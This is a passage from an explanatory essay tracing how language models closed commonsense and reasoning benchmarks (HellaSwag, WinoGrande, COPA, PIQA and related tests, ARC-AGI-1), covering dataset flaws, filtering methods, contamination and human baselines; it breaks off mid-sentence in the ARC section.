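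OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's score with ten examples as 95.3%, which is 0.3 points below the human baseline and well within that baseline's uncertainty. The test therefore closed for general models in March 2023, 46 months after its release. The score is for the base model, which had been pretrained but not yet trained as a chatbot. GPT-4 did as well on activities missing from HellaSwag's training questions (95.7%) as on the others (94.8%), whereas RoBERTa, which had trained on those questions, scored about four points lower on the unfamiliar activities. GPT-4's lack of a similar drop is what one would expect if its score depended little on the quirks of the training set.

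Two things make the comparison with earlier general models less clean. One is the way of asking. Researchers often score each ending separately, by attaching it to the passage and averaging the log-probabilities that the model gives to its *n* tokens (words or pieces of words):

score = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | everything before it)

The ending with the highest average counts as the model's answer. OpenAI instead showed GPT-4 all four endings and asked for a letter, which lets a model compare them. In *What the HellaSwag?*, a later check of the test, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on two open models with 32 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 rose from 84% to 92% when shown all the endings, while the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 went from 87% to 86%. The format could therefore explain part of GPT-4's lead over models scored the first way, but its effect varies too much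 between models to say how much.

The other complication is contamination. Zellers and colleagues never published the test answers, but this protects HellaSwag less than it would most tests, because the right ending to a how-to question is the next passage of a public WikiHow article. GPT-4 was trained on large amounts of web text, which may have included those articles even if it didn't include the test. It scored 98.0% on the how-to questions, above the human score of 96.5%, and 90.1% on the caption questions, below the human score of 94.0%. Memorizing the articles would produce this pattern, but so would lower-quality caption questions.

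### Faults in the questions

The caption questions are indeed worse. Chizhov and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet examine all 10,042 validation questions, which most researchers use in place of the hidden test set. They told Claude which ending was marked correct and asked whether the text was grammatical, whether it made sense, and whether another ending could also be right.

| Claude's judgement | All questions | Captions | How-to |
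|---|---|---|---|
| Passage is ungrammatical | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| At least one wrong ending is nonsense | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Another ending is as good as the official one | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| All four endings are implausible | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Official answer is wrong | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

The knife question has several of these faults. Its passage contains "takes an knife", and two of its wrong endings would make little sense after any passage. The right ending is also by far the longest. When a model scores endings by their average log-probability, longer endings tend to score better because later words have more text before them and are easier to predict. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong one was.

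Claude's figures are a model's estimates, and the 21.1% is probably too high. If two endings were equally good, five voters would choose the official one only about half the time. If that were true of 21.1% of the questions, people would lose between 10 and 11 points and score below 90%, but they scored 95.6%. So people must have seen some reason to prefer the official ending on most of the questions Claude flagged. The 3.7% could be too low, since Claude knew the official answer and may have accepted it too readily. A 2023 blog post by Edwin Chen, of the data-labelling company Surge AI, had estimated from a sample of 300 questions that 36% contain errors of some kind. Chizhov and colleagues put the share much higher, and only 4.9% of the questions counted as high quality in Claude's first round of checks.

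Chizhov and colleagues also repeated the SWAG experiment on newer models. When they removed the passage and kept only the endings, on average 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. From this they argue that HellaSwag does not measure common-sense reasoning and that researchers should stop using it in its present form. Contamination alone cannot explain the result, because many of the unchanged choices were wrong.

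The experiment is stronger than the original in one way, since nobody trained these models on questions without passages. But the 68% understates how much the passage helped. When researchers scored the endings one at a time, Qwen 2.5 32B got 62% right without the passage and 84% with it. HellaSwag's endings, much like SWAG's, reveal a lot about the right answer on their own, but the passage still added 22 points to that model's score.

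To repair the test, Chizhov and colleagues removed questions with bad grammar, nonsensical passages, disputed answers or very uneven endings. They also removed every question that at least seven of ten models had answered correctly without the passage. This left 1,525 questions, or 15.2% of the original, which they called GoldenSwag. Small models did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. Without the passage they scored below chance, largely because the researchers had removed the questions that these same models could answer that way. Larger models did better on GoldenSwag, which suggests that faulty questions had been lowering their scores.

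The faults hardly affect the closure dates. People faced the same kinds of question and still scored 95.6%, so RoBERTa's ten-point gap in 2019 was real. UNICORN and GPT-4 both scored more than three points above the line. The faults matter much more when comparing scores near the top. If 3.7% of the official answers are wrong, a system that always picks the most sensible ending will score about 96%, or slightly less if it guesses wrong on some ambiguous questions. People and GPT-4 had already reached about that level. Captions made up about 35% of the test questions but nearly three-quarters of GPT-4's mistakes, and Claude also found the most wrong and ambiguous answers among them.

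A newer model that scores 98% overall would have to agree with some of the answers that Claude judged wrong. It could do this by remembering the source text or recognizing the style of the real endings, and neither would make it better at everyday reasoning than a model that scores 96%. Zellers and colleagues stopped accepting leaderboard entries in November 2024, with GPT-4 still in first place.

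## WinoGrande: Winograd-style problems at scale

In July 2019 the Allen Institute for AI released WinoGrande, about 44,000 questions in the style of the Winograd schemas. The best score on the original sentences was well below 90%, but that summer a group of RoBERTa models reached 89.0% on a closely related set. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the institute asked whether such models had acquired common sense or learned to exploit accidental patterns in the questions. They suspected that people almost inevitably leave such patterns when they write questions, so they collected many more questions than they needed and used an algorithm to discard the suspect ones.

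### Writing and checking the questions

Crowd workers earned 40 cents for each pair of sentences they wrote. Workers who start from nothing tend to repeat themselves, so each had to pick a word from a random WikiHow article and use it in both sentences. According to *WinoGrande*, this rule made the sentences much more varied in pilot runs. Each sentence had to have 15 to 30 words, share at least 70% of them with the other in its pair, and involve either two people of the same gender or two objects. A blank replaces the pronoun, so the trophy sentence would end "because the ___ is too large".

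The workers wrote 77,000 questions, and three other workers checked each one. A question passed if most of the checkers chose the intended answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the words next to the blank did not give the answer away. About 53,000 questions (68%) passed.

### How AfLite filters them

The checkers could catch word associations that a person notices, such as a racecar being fast. AfLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, looks for patterns that only show up across thousands of questions. Unlike SWAG's filter, which swapped wrong endings, it deletes whole questions. It is also much cheaper, because the large network processes each question only once:

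1. The researchers fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and then discard those questions.
2. RoBERTa turns each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
3. Sixty-four linear classifiers each train on the embeddings of 10,000 randomly chosen questions, then predict the answers to all the others. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so it can only learn simple patterns.
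4. Each question gets a score, which is the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
5. AfLite deletes the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until a round deletes fewer than 500 questions or fewer than 10,000 remain.

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers make a prediction for each question. If 40 of them are right, the question scores 0.8 and AfLite may delete it. After more than 60 rounds, 12,282 questions were left. The researchers used 1,767 of these for the test set, 1,267 for the development (validation) set and 9,248 for training. They also put about 31,700 deleted questions back into the training set, which brought it to 40,938.

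Here is one pair that AfLite deleted and one that it kept:

- **Deleted:** A monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks, because he finds them exciting (the balls) or dull (the blocks).
- **Kept:** Robert gets up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so he has less time (Robert) or more time (Samuel) to get ready for school.

In the monkey pair, "loves" and "exciting" are both positive, while "ignores" and "dull" are both negative. A program can find the answer by matching the tone of the words. That doesn't work for the Robert and Samuel pair, where the program has to connect getting up late with having less time.

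To measure the effect of the filter, the researchers reduced each embedding to a single number. They then compared the distribution p of those numbers for questions where the first option is right with the distribution q for questions where the second is right, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and grows as they become easier to tell apart. AfLite reduced it from 2.53 to 0.12. Deleting questions at random left it at 2.51, and a filter based on single words reduced it only to 2.42. AfLite's designers measured the divergence with the same RoBERTa embeddings they had used for filtering, so a different model might still find patterns in the remaining questions.

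AfLite also can't separate superficial patterns from real knowledge, because it deletes any question whose answer is easy to read from RoBERTa's embeddings. The monkey pair, for example, is arguably a fair question, since people do prefer toys that excite them. A footnote in the paper supports this doubt. RoBERTa did no better than guessing when trained only on the 9,248 questions AfLite had kept, but it scored 74.7% when trained on 10,234 questions from the full training set, most of which AfLite had deleted. So training on the deleted questions helped RoBERTa answer the ones AfLite had kept. RoBERTa may have learned a real skill from them, or a weaker form of the same patterns may have survived the filter.

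### The gap at launch

People scored 94.0% on the test questions, by majority vote of three crowd workers, which puts the closure line at 89.0%. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on all 40,938 questions and 59.4% after training on about 2% of them. The fourteen language models that Trinh and Le had combined dropped to 50.9%, about what guessing would give. Crowd workers had scored 96.5% on the original Winograd sentences, so their score fell by only 2.5 points on WinoGrande, while RoBERTa's fell by 11.

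Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that the models of the day would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people. Even that was probably too optimistic for RoBERTa, which gained only 4.4 points the last time its training data quadrupled. But larger models soon did much better with the same data. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas*, fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 and got these test scores:

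| Training questions | RoBERTa | T5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 50.4% | 68.3% |
| 640 | 58.6% | 70.5% |
| 2,558 | 67.6% | 77.6% |
| 10,234 | 74.7% | 82.4% |
| 40,938 | 79.1% | 84.6% |

With a quarter of the training data, T5 already did better than RoBERTa with all of it.

### Why fine-tuned systems got there first

| Date | System | Training on WinoGrande questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes | 79.1% |
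| March 2020 | T5-3B | Yes | 84.6% |
| May 2020 | UnifiedQA | Yes | 89.4% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, few-shot | No | 77.7% |
| March 2021 | UNICORN | Yes | 91.2% |
| February 2022 | ST-MoE-32B | Yes | 96.1% (development set) |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, few-shot | No | 87.5% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, five examples | No | 88.5% |

The first score above the line came from Khashabi, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *UnifiedQA*. They trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on nine collections of questions in different formats before fine-tuning it on WinoGrande. The model's score of 89.4% is only 0.4 points above the line, which is less than one standard error on 1,767 questions. UNICORN's score is clearly above the line.

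UNICORN's accuracy on the leaderboard was 91.2%, according to Kocijan and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues give its result as 86.6%, which is below the line, but that figure is the area under a curve of accuracy against the amount of training data, a measure that rewards learning from few examples. The UNICORN paper came out in March 2021, though the leaderboard entry may have a different date. A year later, *ST-MoE* (2022) reported 96.1% on the development set, two points above human accuracy.

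General models were far behind. Wizwand's *Commonsense Reasoning on Winogrande v1.1 (test)*, an online table of results, lists GPT-3 at 70.2% when given no examples and 77.7% when given several. UnifiedQA, published in the same month as GPT-3, scored almost 12 points above the higher figure with about a sixteenth of the parameters.

Lin and colleagues' experiment helps explain the difference. On the development set, T5-3B scored 60.8% without fine-tuning, 71.8% after training on 160 questions and 85.4% after training on the full training set. A model can't learn much about the world from 160 sentences, so the first 11 points probably came from learning the task, which a few examples in a prompt can also help a general model do. The other 14 points came only after training on tens of thousands more questions. Some of that gain may come from better reasoning, but the training and test questions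 also came from the same pool of crowd workers, and a fine-tuned model can learn how those workers tend to write and settle doubtful cases. A general model that sees five examples has little chance to learn this.

GPT-4 fell 1.5 points short of the line. Another results table, HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Winogrande*, lists Claude 3 Opus at 88.5%, half a point short, a gap small enough to be due to chance. WinoGrande therefore has no firm closure date for general models, though 2024 is a reasonable estimate.

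Newer scores do little to settle the date. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of three or five copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored between 88.9% and 96.3% when given no false information. But they answered only 27 questions, so these scores represent 24 to 26 correct answers. Other researchers use WinoGrande to measure how much a model's performance drops when they shrink it. *MoE Pathfinder* (2025) reports that the open model Mixtral-8x7B scored 75.6% at the lighter of two levels of pruning and 74.2% at the heavier one.

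New models can no longer get an official test score. The institute, now called Ai2, never published the test answers, and it announced that its leaderboards would stop taking submissions in mid-May 2025. Developers can still test models on the development set, whose answers are public.

### Faulty questions

Kocijan and colleagues object that many of the filtered questions are not Winograd schemas. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is who had terrible nerves. "Anxiety" and "nerves" often occur together, so word association is enough to find the answer. In another, the tables were round and the tablecloths square, and the question is which were square. A third, about choosing a knife over a gun for a duel, is hard for anyone to follow.

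They also found that 56% of the filtered questions had lost their twin, whereas WinoGrande's makers had put the figure at about a third. This weakens the protection that pairing gave the original challenge, because a rule that ignores the special word can score above 50% once AfLite has deleted one sentence of a pair.

Kocijan and colleagues give examples of the other faults but don't count them. *WinoWhat*, a University of Antwerp study, reviewed the 1,267 development questions and rejected 82 (6.5%) for bad grammar, giveaway associations and similar problems. If that rate is typical, the faults are too few to explain the 15-point gap at launch. They matter more for small differences near the top, such as the two points between ST-MoE-32B and people.

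### Rewording the questions

The Antwerp researchers also reworded the development questions so that the blank comes at the end. In this style, the question about Robert and Samuel might end "so the one with less time to get ready was ___". A system that understands the situation should do about equally well on both versions. The researchers tested ten models from three open families, and all of them did worse on the reworded questions, by 6 to 12 points:

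| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 74% | 68% |
| OPT 66B (Meta) | 69% | 58% |

The researchers found little sign of memorisation, the most obvious explanation. They found none of the development questions in the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models, yet the largest Pythia model's score still dropped from 63% to 52%. They found 22 of the questions, all quoted in academic papers, in a public collection that stood in for the training data of the first Llama models. The Llama models did not do significantly better on those, although 22 questions are too few to rule out a modest effect. Most models also did worse on reworded versions of 100 hidden test questions, which the researchers had labelled themselves.

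The researchers conclude that WinoGrande overstates how well models reason. Models did score lower on the reworded questions, but the rewording also required a different scoring method. For the original questions, the researchers used Trinh and Le's partial score, which depends only on the text after the blank. In the reworded questions, nothing important follows the blank, so they scored the probability of the option itself. A model may then prefer "Robert" to "Samuel" just because Robert is the more common name. The researchers accept that the scoring change could explain the drop, though they consider the new method a better test of understanding.

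Two other details weaken the conclusion. Three people checked a sample of 100 rewordings and unanimously accepted only 85, so some of the lost points may come from clumsy sentences. The largest Gemma 2 model scored 66% on the original wording, whereas Google had reported 83.7%, so the set-up evidently understated what at least one model could do.

All the models tested in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and none wrote out its reasoning before answering. The researchers used GPT-4o and o1-preview to help draft the rewordings, but did not report how well either model answered them. The study therefore does not show whether models from 2025 and 2026 would lose points in the same way.

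## Physical and social commonsense questions, from COPA to PIQA

Four other tests cover everyday causes, places, people and objects. COPA dates from 2011, like the Winograd challenge. The other three came out between November 2018 and November 2019, when pretrained models were already replacing older methods.

| Test | Released | Questions | Human baseline | Best system at release | First closed |
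|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 2011 | 1,000 | 99% or 100% | 65.4% | October 2019 or by January 2021 |
| CommonsenseQA | November 2018 | 12,247 | 88.9% | 55.9% | December 2021 |
| Social IQa | April 2019 | 37,588 | 84.4% | 64.5% | By March 2021 |
| PIQA | November 2019 | About 21,000 | 94.9% | 77.1% | March 2021 |

### COPA: eight years of word counts, then pretraining

Each question in COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, gives a short event and two possible causes or effects, and the test-taker picks the more plausible one. In one example on the test's web page, Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, a man broke his toe, and the possible causes are that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. Half of the 1,000 questions are for development and half for testing.

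The early programs relied on which words tend to occur together. Gordon, Bejan and Sagae (2011), in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories*, counted words in stories that people had posted on their weblogs. They then calculated the pointwise mutual information between a word *x* in the cause and a word *y* in the effect:

PMI(x, y) = log( P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) )

Suppose "dropped" and "broke" each occur in 1% of passages. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.01% of passages. If they actually occur together in 0.05%, the ratio of actual to expected is 5 and the score is positive. The program picks the alternative whose words score higher with the words of the event. This works for "hammer" and "broke", but "sock" also often occurs with "toe", which can raise the score of the wrong alternative.

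This method scored 65.4%. Later programs also used linking words that signal a cause, and counted phrases as well as single words, but by 2017 the best score was only 71.4%. That was well above the 50% expected from guessing, but closer to it than to human performance.

Pretrained models raised COPA scores within a year. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba et al., 2019) lists scores of 70.5% to 76.5% for fine-tuned BERT and 90.6% for RoBERTa, though the paper's own three runs of RoBERTa averaged 87.7%. In October 2019, Google's *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* reported 94.8% for T5.

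Whether T5 closed COPA depends on which human score is the baseline. SuperGLUE, which includes COPA, gives the human score as 100%, so a system needs 475 of the 500 test questions to close it, and T5's score amounts to 474. Against an older human score of 99.0%, T5 passed with four questions to spare. A group of DeBERTa models from Microsoft later closed the test by either baseline with 98.4%, according to OpenCodePapers' online results table, *question answering on copa*. The table dates this result to June 2020, when the first DeBERTa paper appeared, but Synced's *Microsoft DeBERTa Tops Human Performance on SuperGLUE NLU Benchmark* (2021) reported the enlarged model's SuperGLUE result only in January 2021. In 2022 Google's PaLM answered every question correctly after fine-tuning.

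### What COPA's answers give away

Kavumba and colleagues found accidental clues in COPA's answers. In 106 of the 500 development questions, which researchers use for training, the word "a" appears in only one of the two answers, and that answer is right 57.5% of the time. "The" appears more often in wrong answers. RoBERTa scored 59.6% when it was given only the answers and not the event, while guessing would score about 50%.

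To remove these clues, the researchers wrote a mirrored version of each training question, with the same two answers but a new event that makes the other answer right. In one original question, a stain came out of a shirt because "I bleached the shirt", not because "I patched the shirt". In the mirrored version, the shirt no longer has a hole, so patching is right. Each answer in the resulting dataset, Balanced COPA, is right once and wrong once, so a model can't tell whether it is right from its wording alone. Crowd workers scored 97% on a sample of Balanced COPA and 100% on a sample of the original.

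The researchers also split the original test questions into the 190 that RoBERTa had got right in all three runs without seeing the event, which they called "easy", and the other 310, which they called "hard".

| System | Training questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (2017) | None | 75.3% | 69.0% |
| BERT | 500 original | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | 500 balanced | 76.8% | 72.8% |
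| RoBERTa | 500 original | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 88.9% | 89.0% |

Most of BERT's lead over the word counts came from the easy questions, so the clues explain much of its progress. They explain little of RoBERTa's progress, because RoBERTa was 16 points ahead of the word counts on the hard questions. With the same number of training questions, balancing lowered RoBERTa's score by about four points on the easy questions and did not change it on the hard ones. Its higher score with 1,000 balanced questions may be due to more training.

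A later paper, *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022), shuffled the words of each answer, and RoBERTa still averaged 78%. This is evidence that many COPA questions need little more than knowing which things go together, because a person who saw "dropped", "hammer" and "foot" in any order could also guess how the man broke his toe. The paper treats the result as evidence of superficial clues, but it is weaker evidence for that.

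### Three larger tests

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) built its questions from ConceptNet, a database that links everyday concepts. Crowd workers saw one concept with three others linked to it in the same way, such as "river" with "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". For each of the three, they wrote a question that it answered but the other two did not. One question asks where to stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet. The answer is a bridge, and the other choices are a waterfall, a valley, a stream and the bottom. These closely related choices made the test hard. BERT scored 55.9%, but 92.3% when the researchers replaced the wrong answers with random concepts.

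Social IQa tests reasoning about people's motives, feelings and next steps. In one question, Alex spills food all over the floor, and the choices for what Alex will want to do next are to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. In *SocialIQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) tried to make the wrong answers read like right ones. They asked workers a different question about the same event, such as what Alex needed to do beforehand, and used the replies as wrong answers. BERT often chose answers with the wrong timing. For example, it predicted that Remy, who was checking in to a hotel, would next want to "arrive at a hotel".

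PIQA (Physical Interaction: Question Answering) tests knowledge of how to do practical things. One question is whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a tin can or a trash bag and tying it with a rubber band. For *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) had workers take ideas from instructables.com, a website of do-it-yourself projects, because people otherwise kept thinking of the same few tools. The researchers then used AfLite, the filter from WinoGrande, to remove questions with patterns that gave away the answer. RoBERTa was right 90% of the time when the two solutions differed only by the word "spoon", but close to chance when they differed by "before", "after", "top" or "bottom".

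### Training one model on several tests

UNICORN, the model that closed HellaSwag, started as the 11-billion-parameter T5. T5 turns every task into text in, text out, so one model can train on tests with different formats. Lourie and colleagues trained it on six commonsense tests together, then fine-tuned a copy on each one. (WinoGrande's copy first trained on the other five.)

UNICORN scored 90.1% on PIQA, 83.2% on Social IQa and 93.9% on HellaSwag. It also scored 91.8% on Cosmos QA, a test about everyday stories, and 87.3% on αNLI, a test about choosing the best explanation for events. Its 86.6% on WinoGrande is the area under its learning curve, not its accuracy. It scored 94.0% on CycIC and 79.3% on CommonsenseQA, which were outside the training shared by the other six tests.

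With these scores, UNICORN closed PIQA and Social IQa. It passed PIQA's closure line of 89.9% by only 0.2 points, or about six questions. It passed Social IQa's line by almost four points, so an earlier system may have crossed that line first. Sap and colleagues had estimated that BERT would need nearly a million training questions to pass 80% on Social IQa. UNICORN did so with the existing 33,410, plus the training questions from the other tests.

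To measure how much training on one test helps with others, Lourie and colleagues used a smaller T5 with 770 million parameters. Training it first on the other five tests raised its score on each test, by between 0.2 points (HellaSwag) and 2.0 points (PIQA). Training it first on GLUE, a collection of more general language tasks, raised its PIQA score by only 0.6 points. The extra training helped most when a test had few training questions. With it, the model needed about 5,000 CommonsenseQA questions to do as well as it otherwise did with 10,000.

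This is likely because the tests overlap in format and subject, so training on one helps with another. Sap and colleagues had found a similar effect with BERT. Training it on Social IQa before COPA raised its average COPA score from 75.0% to 80.1%, while training it first on a similar amount of data from SWAG gave 76.2%. The comparison with GLUE is less clear-cut because T5 had already been trained on GLUE.

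Model size probably mattered more than shared training. The smaller T5 scored 80.2% on PIQA's development questions without it and 82.2% with it, still about eight points below UNICORN's test score.

CommonsenseQA closed nine months later. *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (2021) describes KEAR, a Microsoft system that looks up facts and adds them to the question before a language model answers. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI milestone*, the facts come from ConceptNet, a dictionary and other question sets, and the final answer is a majority vote of 39 models. On the development questions, the lookups raised one DeBERTa model's score from 83.8% to 90.8%. On the test, the 39 models together scored 89.4% and a single model scored 86.1%, both above the closure line of 83.9%.

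Microsoft presented this as better than human performance, but the human score comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of about three points. KEAR also had access to ConceptNet, which people lacked. Tel Aviv University's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* warns that systems with this access may be able to rule out the one wrong answer that workers made up.

### General models and disputed answers

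General models at first did much worse on Social IQa than on PIQA. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives a few-shot score of 82.8% on PIQA, 12 points below the human score. On Social IQa, *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) reports 55% for GPT-3, below the score of a fine-tuned BERT. Both results are now out of date. On CommonsenseQA, Google's PaLM 2 passed the human score in May 2023 with 90.4%, according to HyperAI's *common sense reasoning on commonsenseqa*. The model was given a few examples and wrote out its reasoning, and its final answer was the most common of several sampled answers.

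GPT-3's trouble with Social IQa may be partly due to questionable official answers. In one question, Sydney wakes up, gets ready to start the day and puts on some clothes. The official answer is that Sydney will want to go to work, but going to the pool is also reasonable. One CommonsenseQA question is where you may be if you are buying pork chops at a corner shop. The official answer is Iowa, although "town" is also a choice. The checks were too loose to remove such questions, since CommonsenseQA kept any question that at least one of two checkers got right.

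*CIKQA* (2022) describes common sense as a kind of preference rather than fixed knowledge. *PROST* (2021) argues that social questions are often subjective, while physical ones have well-defined answers. PIQA's physical questions only partly fit this description. Some have two workable solutions, one more convenient than the other, and Bisk and colleagues found that some model answers marked wrong on the development questions were correct.

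Errors in the answer key lower people's scores too, so they better explain why scores stay below 100% than why a model trails people. But shared assumptions could widen the gap on Social IQa, where crowd workers chose the answers by majority vote and other crowd workers supplied the human baseline. If both groups assume that someone getting dressed is going to work, a model that answers "the pool" is marked wrong where people are marked right. Fine-tuned models can learn such assumptions from thousands of examples, but a few-shot model sees too few to do so.

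UNICORN's score on Social IQa was 1.2 points below the human score, about one standard error, so there was no clear gap. On PIQA it scored almost five points below people. Disputed answers may account for some of that difference, but working out how much would require counting them.

### Global PIQA: the same idea in more than 100 languages

PIQA is in English, and many of its ideas come from one American website. *Global PIQA* (2025) extends the approach to 141 language varieties, with the help of more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries. It has two parts:

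- **Local questions:** speakers of 136 language varieties wrote 100 questions each, with two possible answers. About 60% involve local food, customs or other things specific to a culture.
- **Translated questions:** 103 questions with four possible answers, meant to depend little on culture, appear in 131 varieties. Native speakers corrected the machine translations.

Differences between languages caused problems even in the second part. The organisers dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both.

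The newest results are for models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these commercial systems average more than 90% on both the local and the translated questions. The best open model tested, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averages 84.9% on the local questions and 82.4% on the translated ones. On the translated questions, it scores 91.0% in well-resourced languages and 75.0% in low-resource ones. Its average is 88.1% for European languages and 60.5% for those of Sub-Saharan Africa.

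The gaps are much larger in some languages than the averages suggest. Guessing would give 25% on the translated questions, and no model scored above 33% in Ekpeye or 37% in Idoma, both spoken in Nigeria, so the models evidently had little ability in either language. In Lingala, the best score was 92% on the translated questions but 72% on the local ones, which suggests that the models were much better at the language than at questions about local life. The local questions vary in difficulty from one language to another, so they are less reliable than the translated ones for comparing languages.

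Native speakers checked every question in Global PIQA, but it has no measured human score, so we can't say whether models have closed the test. The best models would probably be near the human score in most of the languages, but no model reached 90% in 12 of the 136 varieties with local questions.

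## ARC-AGI-1: grid puzzles, 2019 to 2024

The sentence tests all ask about everyday things that a language model can read about during pretraining. In November 2019, the month PIQA came out, François Chollet of Google released a test designed to make that reading much less useful. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own rule.

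A puzzle usually shows three to five pairs of grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and cells come in ten colours. Here is a small invented puzzle, on black grids with three rows and three columns:

- **Example 1:** the input has a red cell in the top left corner. The output has a blue cell in the top right corner.
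- **Example 2:** the input has red cells at the middle left and bottom centre. The output has blue cells at the middle right and bottom centre.
- **Test:** the input has red cells at the top centre and bottom right.

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right and turn red into blue, so the answer has blue cells at the top centre and bottom left. Example 1 also fits a quarter turn clockwise, or a rule that pushes red cells to the right edge. Example 2 rules out both, because its bottom cell stays in the centre. An answer counts only if every cell is right. With ten colours, there are a billion ways to fill even a grid this small, so a random guess will almost never be right.

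### What the puzzles were meant to measure

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. By this definition, a high score that took a lot of training is poor evidence of intelligence. In ARC, the examples are meant to be the only practice a system gets with each rule. The rules draw on basic ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, goals, counting and simple geometry.

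Chollet published 400 training and 400 evaluation puzzles and kept 200 hidden. The private and semi-private sets now have 100 puzzles each. Nobody matched the sets for difficulty, so scores on different sets may not be comparable.

People find the training puzzles easier than the evaluation puzzles. LeGris and colleagues cite an early study in which people solved 83.8% of 40 training puzzles. In their own, larger study, crowd workers given three attempts at each puzzle averaged 76.2% on the training puzzles, 12 points more than on the evaluation puzzles. With two attempts, the number contests now allow, they averaged 60.2% on the evaluation puzzles.

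Participants varied widely around that average. A third solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. About a quarter left before finishing. The two-attempt average would be 52.4% if they had failed every puzzle they skipped and 65.4% if they had solved them all.

Some later sources confuse the training and evaluation puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the puzzles, gives the average worker's score on the evaluation puzzles as 77%, which appears to be the score on the training puzzles.

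ARC-AGI-1 has two human baselines. The average crowd worker scored 60.2%, which puts the closure line at 55.2%. The two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, which puts the line at about 92.5%.

### Searching through hand-written operations

The first contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. It drew 913 teams and offered $20,000 in prizes. The winner used program search with a library of hand-coded operations such as "mirror left to right", "rotate a quarter turn" or "replace red with blue".

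On the invented puzzle, such a program would first try each operation alone, but none would reproduce the examples. It would then try pairs. "Rotate, then replace red with blue" works for Example 1 but fails on Example 2. "Mirror, then replace red with blue" works for both, so the program would apply it to the test grid and get the right answer.

A library of *n* operations gives *n*^*d* possible programs of *d* steps. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs, which a computer can try quickly, but 100 million four-step programs. The search also fails if the library lacks an operation needed to solve the puzzle.

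*ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 2020 winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles and that this style of program dominated for the next three years. But at least one 2020 team solved each of 49% of the private puzzles, according to ARC Prize (2024), which concluded that many of the puzzles are poor tests of general intelligence because brute force can solve them. The 49% combines the results of hundreds of teams, so it overstates what any one program could do. Still, Vahdati and colleagues put the average ARC-AGI-1 rule at only 1.3 steps, which helps explain why brute force did so well.

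By early 2024, the best score on the private set was 33%. Bigger language models barely helped. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, scored 5%.

### Sampling programs from a language model

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, got much more out of GPT-4o by having it write programs. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes the method:

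1. GPT-4o sees the puzzle as an image and as text, along with a few worked examples of careful reasoning about other puzzles.
2. It writes about 5,000 Python programs that might carry out the rule.
3. A computer runs each program on the puzzle's examples.
4. GPT-4o gets the 12 most promising programs back, with the grids they produced, and writes about 3,000 corrected versions.
5. The programs that reproduce all the examples vote on the answer, and the three most popular answers go in.

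For the invented puzzle, one program might push every red cell to the right edge and turn it blue. It would pass Example 1 but fail Example 2, where the bottom cell would end up in the corner instead of the centre. In step 4, GPT-4o might respond to this error by replacing the push with a mirror.

The language model replaces the hand-written library. It can write any operation that Python allows, and it tends to generate sensible ones first, which matters because thousands of random Python programs would almost never include the right one.

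Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. With Greenblatt's best prompt and no corrections, the score for *k* programs per puzzle was roughly:

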